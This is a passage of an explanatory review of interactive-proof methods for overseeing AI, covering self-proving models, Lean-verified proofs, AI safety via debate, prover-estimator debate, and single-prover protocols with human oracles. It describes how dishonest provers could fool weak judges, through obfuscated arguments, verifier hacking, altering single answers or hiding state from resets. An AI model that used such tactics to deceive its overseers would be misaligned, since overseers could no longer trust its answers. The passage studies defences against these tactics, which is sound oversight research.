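Developers have since used a similar method on far larger models. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train the Tülu 3 language models, and others applied it to medical reasoning and robotics. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF with an added term that keeps the model from changing too much during training. Paradise (2026) writes in his lecture slides, *Self-Proving Models*, that developers have only "sort of" adopted the method, and that the verifiers have rarely been provably sound.

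Without soundness, a user has no guarantee that an accepted answer is correct. A checker that compares the model's answer with a stored one can reward the model in training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer. A checker that runs a program on ten test cases may accept a program that fails on the eleventh, and training will favour whatever the checker accepts. Paradise lists this problem, which he calls verifier hacking, as an open question. Better scores after such training give Bob evidence about the model's average performance, a kind of evidence he already had.

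*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes self-proving models from most earlier work on provers and verifiers in machine learning. That work used the verifier to improve a model during training, while a self-proving model has to convince its verifier each time someone uses it.

### Proofs that Lean can check

Lean, the proof checker that Anthropic's team used for FlashProve, is already a general verifier of this kind for mathematics. A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. If Lean has no errors, a false statement never passes. Like the coefficients for 212 and 159, a Lean proof is a single message, and the verifier asks no questions. Amit and colleagues therefore count models that write proofs in Lean or similar languages as self-proving models for particular proof systems, along with AlphaGeometry, which proves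 olympiad geometry problems.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to correct them quickly.

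OpenAI made its first corrections the next day, withdrawing three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof and revising 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The same article reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments themselves. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in complexity theory. Experts usually need months or years to review results of this importance, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

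The figures do not measure how often the model could produce a proof that Lean accepts, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and one family may contain several proofs of the same result. But a reader who wants to rely on one of the formalised theorems does not need that rate, because she can check the proof in Lean without trusting the model or OpenAI.

She still has to read the statement of the theorem. If its assumptions contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted recommends that laboratories supply formal proofs whenever possible, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this advice was not an endorsement of the results. The group also says that people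 must still understand the arguments and take responsibility for them.

### Questions that have no verifier

Most questions people ask language models are not theorems. Gozon and Tian give the example of someone who asks what to say to a professor. The theory of self-proving models does not apply to such a question, because no function F defines the correct reply and so nobody can write a verifier for it or prove one sound.

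Amit and colleagues limit their claim to the tasks for which an interactive proof exists, and they leave open which tasks those are. In the lecture that Gozon and Tian recorded, the answer to the objection is that translating ordinary language into formal statements (auto-formalisation) is a separate problem, and that solving it would complement self-proving models.

This division of work is reasonable, but soundness then protects the user only from a false proof of the formula, not from a translation that doesn't capture the question. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge design is safe, and a program translates this into a formula about the weight the bridge can carry. If the formula leaves out wind, the model can prove it without error and the bridge may still fall down.

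Even when a task is exactly defined, a verifier may require proofs that are hard for a language model to write. Gozon and Tian doubt that models trained on ordinary text can be expected to produce the polynomials that the protocol for PSPACE requires. Conversations with the verifier may also look very different from the questions users ask, so a model that answers those questions well may have little practice at writing the proofs.

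Current methods also require a separate model for each task. Paradise wants to train one model that receives the verifier's code along with the question and can convince any verifier from a restricted class. He is also working on specialised languages based on Lean, which could make it easier to write sound verifiers for practical tasks. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover, so the verifier may no longer be sound. For tasks like the message to the professor, the only available verifier may be a person.

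## What does a second, opposing prover add when people must judge?

No formula defines what makes a message to a professor good, so a person has to judge it. Theorists model that person as an oracle, which the verifier can question but not inspect. The provers are AI models trained on enough human writing to predict many of the person's answers.

The theorem IP = PSPACE does not hold in this setting. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Debate avoids the problem by adding a second prover that wins whenever the first one loses.

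### Why one prover is not enough

Suppose a prover claims that a person would call exactly three of eight letters polite. The letters are numbered 000 to 111, and g(x1, x2, x3) is 1 for a polite letter and 0 otherwise. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier finishes by evaluating g at a random point such as (5, 10, 7). It could do this for a logical formula because it knew the formula. Here it would have to ask the person about a letter numbered (5, 10, 7), which doesn't exist.

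A polynomial that fits the person's eight answers has a value at that point, but the value depends on all eight answers. To compute it, the verifier would have to ask about every letter, which it was using the protocol to avoid.

No cleverer protocol with a single prover works for every oracle. Suppose a person would approve all of 2^100 possible letters, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. If the person instead disapproved of one letter, the claim would be false, but a dishonest prover could send the same messages as before. A verifier that asks the person about 1,000 letters must check some letters with probability below 1 in 10^27. If the disapproved letter is one of these, the verifier will almost certainly miss it and accept the false claim about as often as the true one. A computer with polynomial memory could check the claim by asking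 about the letters one at a time, so the claim is within PSPACE for this oracle.

A result relativises if it remains true whenever all parties can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that the equality fails for almost every randomly chosen oracle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the PCP theorem also fails with oracles.

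Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall drew a rule of thumb from this in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, the rule is that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving calls this only a heuristic, partly because he has not defined exactly what counts as non-relativising. He would welcome a counterexample, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only where something like a person does the checking, so it does not affect self-proving models with a formal verifier. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because an oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines.

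### Counting complaints

In a debate, two provers, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues proposed training both provers by self-play, the way AlphaZero learned Go. A novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

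The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. In some settings, it is easy to see why it might be true.

Suppose a company has 1,024 letters from customers and wants to know how many are complaints, but only a person can tell whether a letter is a complaint. The true number is 300, but Alice claims 301. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the pile, and claims 150 complaints in the first 512 letters and 151 in the rest. Bob knows the second half contains only 150, so he picks that half. Alice then has to divide the 151 between two groups of 256 letters. If a total is false, at least one of its parts must be false too, and Bob picks a false part each time. After ten steps, one letter is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge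 reads the letter and Alice loses.

If Alice had started with the true total, she could have divided it truthfully at every step, and Bob would have had no false half to pick. Either way, the judge checks ten additions and reads one letter. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a claim about the number of primes below 2^n, and the judge tests only one number at the end.

Without Bob, the judge would have to choose the halves. If Alice is wrong about only one letter, random choices would lead to that letter 1 time in 1,024, and the judge would need 710 attempts for an even chance of catching her. In a debate, Bob solves this problem by pointing to the error, while the sum-check protocol solves it by spreading an error across almost every point of a polynomial.

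### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The general proof uses quantified formulas, such as "for every x there exists a y that differs from x". Bob tries to make the formula false by choosing the value after each "for every", and Alice tries to make it true by choosing the value after each "there exists". If Bob chooses x = 1, Alice chooses y = 0, and the judge checks that the two differ. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false. For a formula with 100 variables, the judge sees 100 bits and evaluates the formula once.

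Every problem in PSPACE translates into such a formula, so every one has a debate. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by the tree calculation that showed IP to be within PSPACE, except that wherever Bob speaks, it takes the smallest of the values that follow instead of their average. The class of problems that debates can decide, called DEBATE, therefore equals PSPACE. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied the same kind of contest, under another name, in 1981.

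This proof relativises because the judge evaluates the formula only at zeros and ones. If the formula depends on whether a letter is polite, the judge asks the person about a real letter. Cross-examination, in which the verifier and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater, extends debate to NEXP. Two cooperating provers can also reach NEXP, but only without an oracle.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues do not expect any trainable model to solve all of PSPACE, but they use the theorem to argue that a weak judge does not necessarily limit what strong debaters can establish.

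The judge may not need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits the judge has to read. Suppose the answer to a question is the output of a circuit with about a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit number, that gate's value and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits in all. The same technique works for every problem in PSPACE, and the number of bits the judge reads is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

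This is close to the minimum. If an answer depends on all 1,024 bits of an input, the judge has to read at least 11 of them. A judge who reads only ten, choosing each position after seeing the previous bits, can reach at most 1,023 different positions across all possible inputs. However, the number of bits is a poor measure of the judge's effort, since one bit may be the answer to a question that takes an expert a week.

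### Debaters with limited time

Bob could refute Alice's count because he knew how many complaints each half contained. No computer could count the complaints in 2^100 letters, so an honest debater might lose for lack of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly efficient debates, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited time.

In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out an entire computation, including the answers she expects the human oracle to give. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier asks the human oracle a fixed number of questions, however large T is. For example, a rater helping to train a model that drafts contracts could judge a few sentences of each contract, and would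 not need to judge more sentences for a longer one.

People do not always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers an oracle that gives each answer with some probability. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves a study out of the analysis and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters. This tests whether Alice predicted the raters' opinion correctly, but the raters may be wrong about the study.

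The number of human answers is then proportional to K², where K measures how much the final result can change when people's answers change slightly. If a procedure picks one of 1,000 questions at random and adopts the answer, K is about 1. If it needs a yes to all 1,000 questions, K is more than 630, because lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of success to 37%. K² is then about 400,000, so asking all 1,000 questions would be far easier.

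Even a fixed number of questions can be large. For K = 1, the paper's protocol formula gives about 20 million human answers for a single disputed step, because the verifier must detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's prediction. The paper's Lean formalisation of the theorem uses different constants.

The greater limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the written-out argument can be too long for any model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to go back to dividing a claim into parts and following only one, as in the count of complaints.

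### When nobody can find the mistake

Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor of N. Bob runs a fast primality test and learns that N is not prime, so he knows she is wrong about one of the ranges. But if he could tell which one at every step, he could find a factor of N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He has to guess, so he does no better than the judge who chose halves of the pile at random. After about 1,000 divisions, he has almost certainly chosen a range with no factor in it, so Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins.

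In the obfuscated-arguments problem, Alice divides an easy question into hard ones, so that both debaters know her argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. The judge cannot simply believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Alice can do this without factoring. To defend a false claim F, she can pick a statement A that neither debater can settle, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, only the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, only the first is false. Bob therefore knows that exactly one assertion is false, but not which. Alice can divide each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

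A judge might become suspicious if A had nothing to do with the question. In 2020, however, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues found that people could build much more natural arguments of this kind. They held debates about physics problems in which the judges knew less physics than the debaters. Debaters defending wrong answers could often build long arguments in which nearly every step was right and their opponents could not find the wrong one. The researchers knew of no reliable way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a sign that debaters may come to rely on obfuscation in some settings.

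### Asking Bob for probabilities

The 2025 paper changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, now called the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until the last level, where the human judge decides whether the remaining statement is true. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other. At each earlier level, the scoring compares Bob's new probabilities with his previous ones in the same way, so he is also penalized for contradicting himself.

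Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is true with probability 90%. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 points. The other time, it is false and she loses 0.9 points. Her average gain is zero, so she has no reason to obfuscate. To do better, she would have to know something about the subclaims that Bob does not.

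The same reply can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can reject the conclusion by saying that exactly one subclaim is false. His probability for each subclaim is then wrong by only ten percentage points, so Alice gains little by exposing him. With several levels of subclaims, her guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ten at each level.

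Honest provers therefore need arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion differs from the true one with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim differs from its true answer with probability at most ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and that 60 of 90 studies did. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of the 60 turn out to be wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 600 of 900 studies.

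The main theorem applies to debates with d levels:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Against any fixed Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more.

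If Alice answers only half the questions correctly, she can therefore get only about half the reward she would get by always being right. If training finds the best strategy for Alice against a Bob who adapts to her, she will answer nearly all questions correctly. This describes her average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

Soundness does not require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses, so the method is cautious but cannot establish everything she knows. Mathematical proofs are a clear example of unstable arguments, because one false step can ruin the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

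Bob's work is efficient only in the sense of complexity theory. The bound on his computation is proportional to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion. The bound also contains 1/η², and η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the difference in rewards to matter. By these formulas, the debate takes less work than writing out all q^d lowest-level subclaims only if ρ² is less than q and the argument is very deep. A trained Bob might need much less computation than the bound allows.

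The theorem also doesn't show how to train this Bob. Its proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find him. The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The last three authors listed on the current version, dated July 2026, found and corrected the error.

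### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones. A search program that could consult the judge picked the moves for both sides.

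The table compares the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels with how often the honest debater won, averaged over games where it moved first and games where its opponent did.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change the false digit | Debate, liar names the false digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in every case, but it helped far more when the liar had to name a false digit in advance. In that version, the honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies in separate games. In each game, it could choose pixels to refute one particular lie, which was easier than ruling out every other digit at once.

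Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. Pointing to an empty spot where an 8 has a line would help show that a 5 is not an 8, but the rules did not allow this.

The experiment shows that an opponent can make a weak judge more accurate when the debaters cannot falsify the evidence. It did not test human judges or arguments in words. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, revealing one pixel each. They found it very hard to lie successfully, but they only played informally.

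### Debates in words

Later researchers used questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, the debaters and the judges were all people. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the right answer in half the cases.

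Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. The lower figures are for judges who saw neither the text nor a debate, so part of the gain came from seeing quotations from the text.

In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker language models as judges. The judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, the judges also did better with debate than alone. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed. These tasks are the closest to the intended use of debate, where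 the debaters reason better than the judge rather than merely knowing more.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that human judges may also show belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggested that majority votes, training or better instructions might help, and that researchers might at least learn which questions people cannot judge reliably. Debate could weaken or strengthen the bias, since trained debaters would learn to influence it in whichever direction helped them win.

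*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches the pessimistic conclusion stated in its title. Its instructions for each debater's turn fix the evidence, the facts, the conclusion and even the order of the sentences, and let only the style vary. This allows a search for effects of persuasion that do not come from the facts. The theorems about debate do not cover such effects, because they treat the judge's answers as the standard of truth.

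In the digit experiment and the debates about texts, the researchers also made sure that one side argued for the right answer. Two trained models might both be wrong, or one might be much more capable than the other. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume otherwise, and look for conditions under which a single prover is enough.

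## Can one prover suffice when the task depends on human judgment?

Chen and colleagues object that debate works only if training gives the debaters good reason to oppose each other, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. They worry most about the last condition, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

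Supporters of debate can answer part of this. In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model, so they are equally able and each gains what the other loses, though both may make the same mistake. Equal ability is not always necessary, because in a doubly efficient debate an honest debater can defeat a far more powerful liar if the whole argument is short enough to write out. Debate also works with any oracle, while the single-prover protocols by Chen and colleagues need special conditions. Guan and colleagues, who are looking for alternatives to debate, concede that the verifier must do substantially more work in these protocols.

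### One lie in a million answers

Suppose a program asks a person a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A single wrong answer reverses the result, so a dishonest prover can change one answer and do everything else correctly. If the verifier asks the person 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the changed answer. To have a 50% chance of finding it, the verifier would need to ask half a million.

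The previous section explained why no single prover can convince a fast verifier of every claim about an oracle if soundness must hold against provers with unlimited power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (ROM stands for random oracle model), proved that limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help. No argument system lets a verifier check every computation that uses a random oracle while doing much less work than the computation itself takes. This holds even if the verifier may ask the prover questions, so commitments and hash functions cannot solve the problem in general. The theorem doesn't rule out protocols that cover only some computations.

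### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Suppose the program reports the majority instead, and the person would answer yes to 600,000 questions and no to 400,000. A prover has to change at least 100,000 answers, or 10% of them, to reverse the majority. If the verifier checks 100 random answers with the person, the probability that it misses all the changed ones is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. This bound would be the same for a billion questions with the same 60 to 40 split.

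Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer leads the program to ask different questions later, correct answers to those questions do not count as wrong.

Their definition requires this for every possible input, which rules out a simple majority vote, because some inputs may split the answers almost evenly. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question. Either way, the verifier needs some reason to believe the margin exists, because the guarantee fails without it.

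A majority vote hardly needs a prover. The verifier could ask the person roughly 400 random questions and take the majority answer, which would be wrong with about the same probability, 0.00003. A prover becomes useful when working out the questions or how to combine the answers takes a long computation. For example, a program might read hundreds of pages of a company's records, pick out passages to ask a lawyer about, and then weigh the replies.

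### A record that only the prover has

An honest prover runs the whole program and records every question with its answer. The verifier has to check that this record leads to the claimed output and that the answers in it are the person's, but reading the entire record would take too long.

Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string. The guarantee is weaker than usual, because the verifier has to reject with high probability only if more than a chosen fraction of the string's positions would have to change to make the claim true.

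For a robust computation, this is enough, because if the claimed output is wrong, every record that supports it differs from the true record in more than a fraction ε of its entries. A verifier that could read a few entries of the true record would therefore almost certainly reject.

But the record is in the prover's hands, and the prover could invent each entry after hearing which one the verifier wants. If the program's questions don't depend on earlier answers, the protocol deals with this as follows:

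1. The prover and verifier carry out the proof of proximity up to the point where the verifier names the entries it wants to read. In the known protocols, all the reading can wait until the end.
2. The prover sends these entries. The verifier puts each question to the person and rejects if any answer differs from the prover's. It also completes the check that the proof of proximity requires.
3. The prover shows that the program really does ask these questions at these positions. No human answers are involved in this calculation, so the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can prove it.

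Without the third step, the prover could replace an awkward question with one whose correct answer suits it. The three steps together make a prover almost certain to fail if it sends anything other than the true entries.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A program might first ask which letters are complaints and then whether each complaint is justified. The layer-by-layer protocol can no longer check the later questions, because they depend on the person's earlier answers.

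Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels and work backwards. In this example, the verifier first reads a few entries from both levels. The prover then gives another proof of proximity, which shows that the selected questions about justified complaints follow from the answers about which letters are complaints. At the end of this proof, the verifier reads a few more of the answers about which letters are complaints. The layer-by-layer protocol can check the corresponding questions, because those questions depend only on the program's input. A program with more levels needs one proof of proximity for each.

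However, the second proof shows only that the later questions follow from some record close to the true one, and there may be many such records. Changing a few answers about which letters are complaints would change which letters the program asks about next, and the prover could choose a convenient record after learning what the verifier wants to read.

To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of each level's record at the start. Chen and colleagues build the checksum from an error-correcting code so that no two records close to the true one have the same checksum. Suppose a record has four answers, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and at most one may be wrong. The checksum could consist of the number of 1s and the sum of their positions. If the true record is 1011, the prover might consider 1001 or 1010. Both contain two 1s, but the positions of the 1s add up to 5 in the first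 and 4 in the second, so the checksums differ and the prover cannot switch between the records later.

The checksum thus leaves at most one possible record close to the true one at the first level. That record determines the questions at the next level, where another checksum leaves at most one, and so on. The verifier divides the tolerance ε equally among the levels so that the deviations together cannot change the output.

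Such a checksum needs about 200,000 numbers to allow for 100,000 wrong answers in a million. But a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can run the protocol allowing for only 0.1%. The checksum then has about 2,000 numbers, though the verifier has to ask the person about 100 times as many questions.

### What the verifier has to do

When the questions do not depend on each other, the verifier asks the person a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however many the program asks. The verifier's computing time grows with the length of the input, with 1/ε, and with the number of wrong answers allowed multiplied by the depth of the computation. The number of rounds is roughly proportional to the depth. If the questions form several levels, all three quantities are multiplied by about the number of levels. These estimates ignore logarithmic factors.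 Soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

The protocol takes less work if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. The prover commits to its entire record with a Merkle tree and uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a record that matches the root and leads to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and checks them with the person. For ε = 10%, that is 20 entries, and a record with more than 10% wrong answers passes with probability at most 12%. Repetition lowers this probability. The tree fixes every entry at once, so the protocol needs neither checksums nor a separate proof for each level. The number of rounds is constant, and apart from logarithmic and cryptographic factors, the verifier's computing time depends only on 1/ε and the length of the input.

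Guan and colleagues achieve similar savings without cryptography when the prover is a model running on a machine that the verifier controls, so the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. The prover computes a long encoded record but doesn't send it. To read each position, the verifier resets the prover to the moment after it computed the record and asks only about that position. The prover's answer then cannot depend on the verifier's other questions, as if each question had gone to a separate prover. The method fails if a dishonest model can store information somewhere that the reset does not erase. The verifier also has to study the program once in advance, which takes about as long as running it.

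The test's oracle was the kind of judge that Irving and colleagues had used in their debates about handwritten digits. The program queried it up to 67 million times on whether six pixels came from a particular digit, and reported the majority answer. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries for a soundness error of 2^−40. With a margin of only 10%, random checks would need about 264. The verifier saved computing time over running the program directly only above about seven million judgments, and at the largest size it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the program.

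### When the oracle is a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for computations whose result can change because of a single wrong answer. The verifier needs only one query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 97, and the program queries it on 3 and 5. The prover writes the questions as a polynomial G with G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, which gives G(z) = 2z + 1. It writes the answers as F(z) = (2z + 1)², so that F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25. It commits to both polynomials and proves that a program given these questions and answers produces the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point, say z = 10. The prover reveals G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 53, and the verifier asks the oracle to square 21. The oracle returns 441 modulo 97, which is 53 and matches F(10).

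If the prover had committed to 26 as the square of 5, its F would be a different polynomial of degree at most 2. It could agree with the correct polynomial at no more than two of the 97 points, so the verifier would almost certainly find a mismatch. In practice the prime is far larger. The verifier's computing time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of that length. As with Kilian's protocol, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

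The oracle must be able to answer at the random point, which may not correspond to any real question. This problem prevented the sum-check protocol from working with human judgment. Such an oracle is more realistic for a database. A database with about a million yes-or-no entries can be turned into a polynomial in 20 variables, with no variable raised to a power above one. But the polynomial's value at a random point depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. Chen and colleagues regard this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

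### Signed judgments

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares three ways around the limit that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved. Debate relies on an honest opponent, the protocol of Chen and colleagues relies on a robust computation, and the paper's own method relies on a trusted signer. In this method, the person who gives a judgment digitally signs the question and the answer. The prover then proves that every answer in its record has a valid signature, so the verifier doesn't need to ask the person anything.

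In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) use signatures to produce a short proof that anyone can check and that the prover can update as a computation continues. The method works even for the parity of a million judgments. However, experts must first make and sign all of those judgments, so the method saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce the experts' work.

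Without signatures, such a proof needs a robust computation and a verifier with a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a public verifier that tosses no coins cannot replace this one, even for a majority vote, if it makes few queries and the public data for checking proofs are much shorter than the input. A dishonest prover could work out which answers the public verifier would check and lie only about the others.

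Signatures also protect private data. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, an employer wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a doctor's judgment of confidential medical records. If the employer checked random entries with the doctor, it would see parts of the records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no zero-knowledge protocol works for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier may take longer than the computation itself. With signatures, such a protocol exists, provided the doctor signs only genuine judgments.

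### Is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change means little. They suggest that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

The paper's leading example shows how hard this can be. To approve a legal contract, one has to know that every passage is correct. If a contract has 1,000 passages and one of them is ruinous, a prover has to change only one answer in 1,000 to hide it. The verifier would need thousands of checks, more than the number of passages. Asking 11 people about each passage makes an accidental error less likely, but a prover then has to change only six answers in 11,000, an even smaller share. The computation would be robust if the client only needed to know whether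 most passages are correct.

Majority votes also protect only against random errors. If the true split is 60 to 40 and people misjudge a random 5% of cases, the result is about 59 to 41. But suppose that 450,000 of a million reviews are favourable and another 150,000 are sarcastic complaints that everyone takes for praise. People's answers then give a 60 to 40 majority in favour, although 55% of the reviews are unfavourable. Every check succeeds because the prover's record matches what people say, and asking more people would not help. In a debate, an opponent could at least point out the sarcasm before the judge decides, although the theorems about debate do not cover this either.

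Even an honest prover needs the person's answer to every question the program asks, so in practice it would have to predict most of them. A model that predicts 99% correctly would pass 100 checks only 37% of the time, because a single mismatch leads to rejection. A verifier could allow a few mismatches but would then need more checks to catch a liar.

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether their protocols are efficient in practice. The experiment with handwritten digits begins to test efficiency, but it used a neural network as the oracle and a majority vote as the program. They also ask whether a theory of redundancy could show how to make tasks robust, and whether other assumptions about the computation or the oracle would let a single prover suffice.

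All of these protocols start from a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, but that the verifier doesn't have time to run. Chen and colleagues' last question is whether a verifier could check a prover's work without such a program, on tasks that people don't know how to do.

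## Do the guarantees survive when prover and verifier are trained models or people?

When nobody can write a program for a task, developers can train a neural network as the verifier or use a person instead. Either choice weakens soundness. A mathematician can prove that the verifier for common divisors rejects every wrong answer, whatever the prover sends. For a trained verifier, researchers can only measure how often it rejected wrong answers from the provers they tried, and a stronger prover may find an argument that gets it to accept a wrong answer.

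### Why the verifier should choose first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a prover and a verifier together. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that is right. The prover sends a single message, like a written proof, and the verifier then answers.

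In one experiment, each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares that contains one plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it needs the prover to tell it where to look. Ideally, the prover sends the position of the plus, and the verifier looks there and answers yes only if it sees a blue plus.

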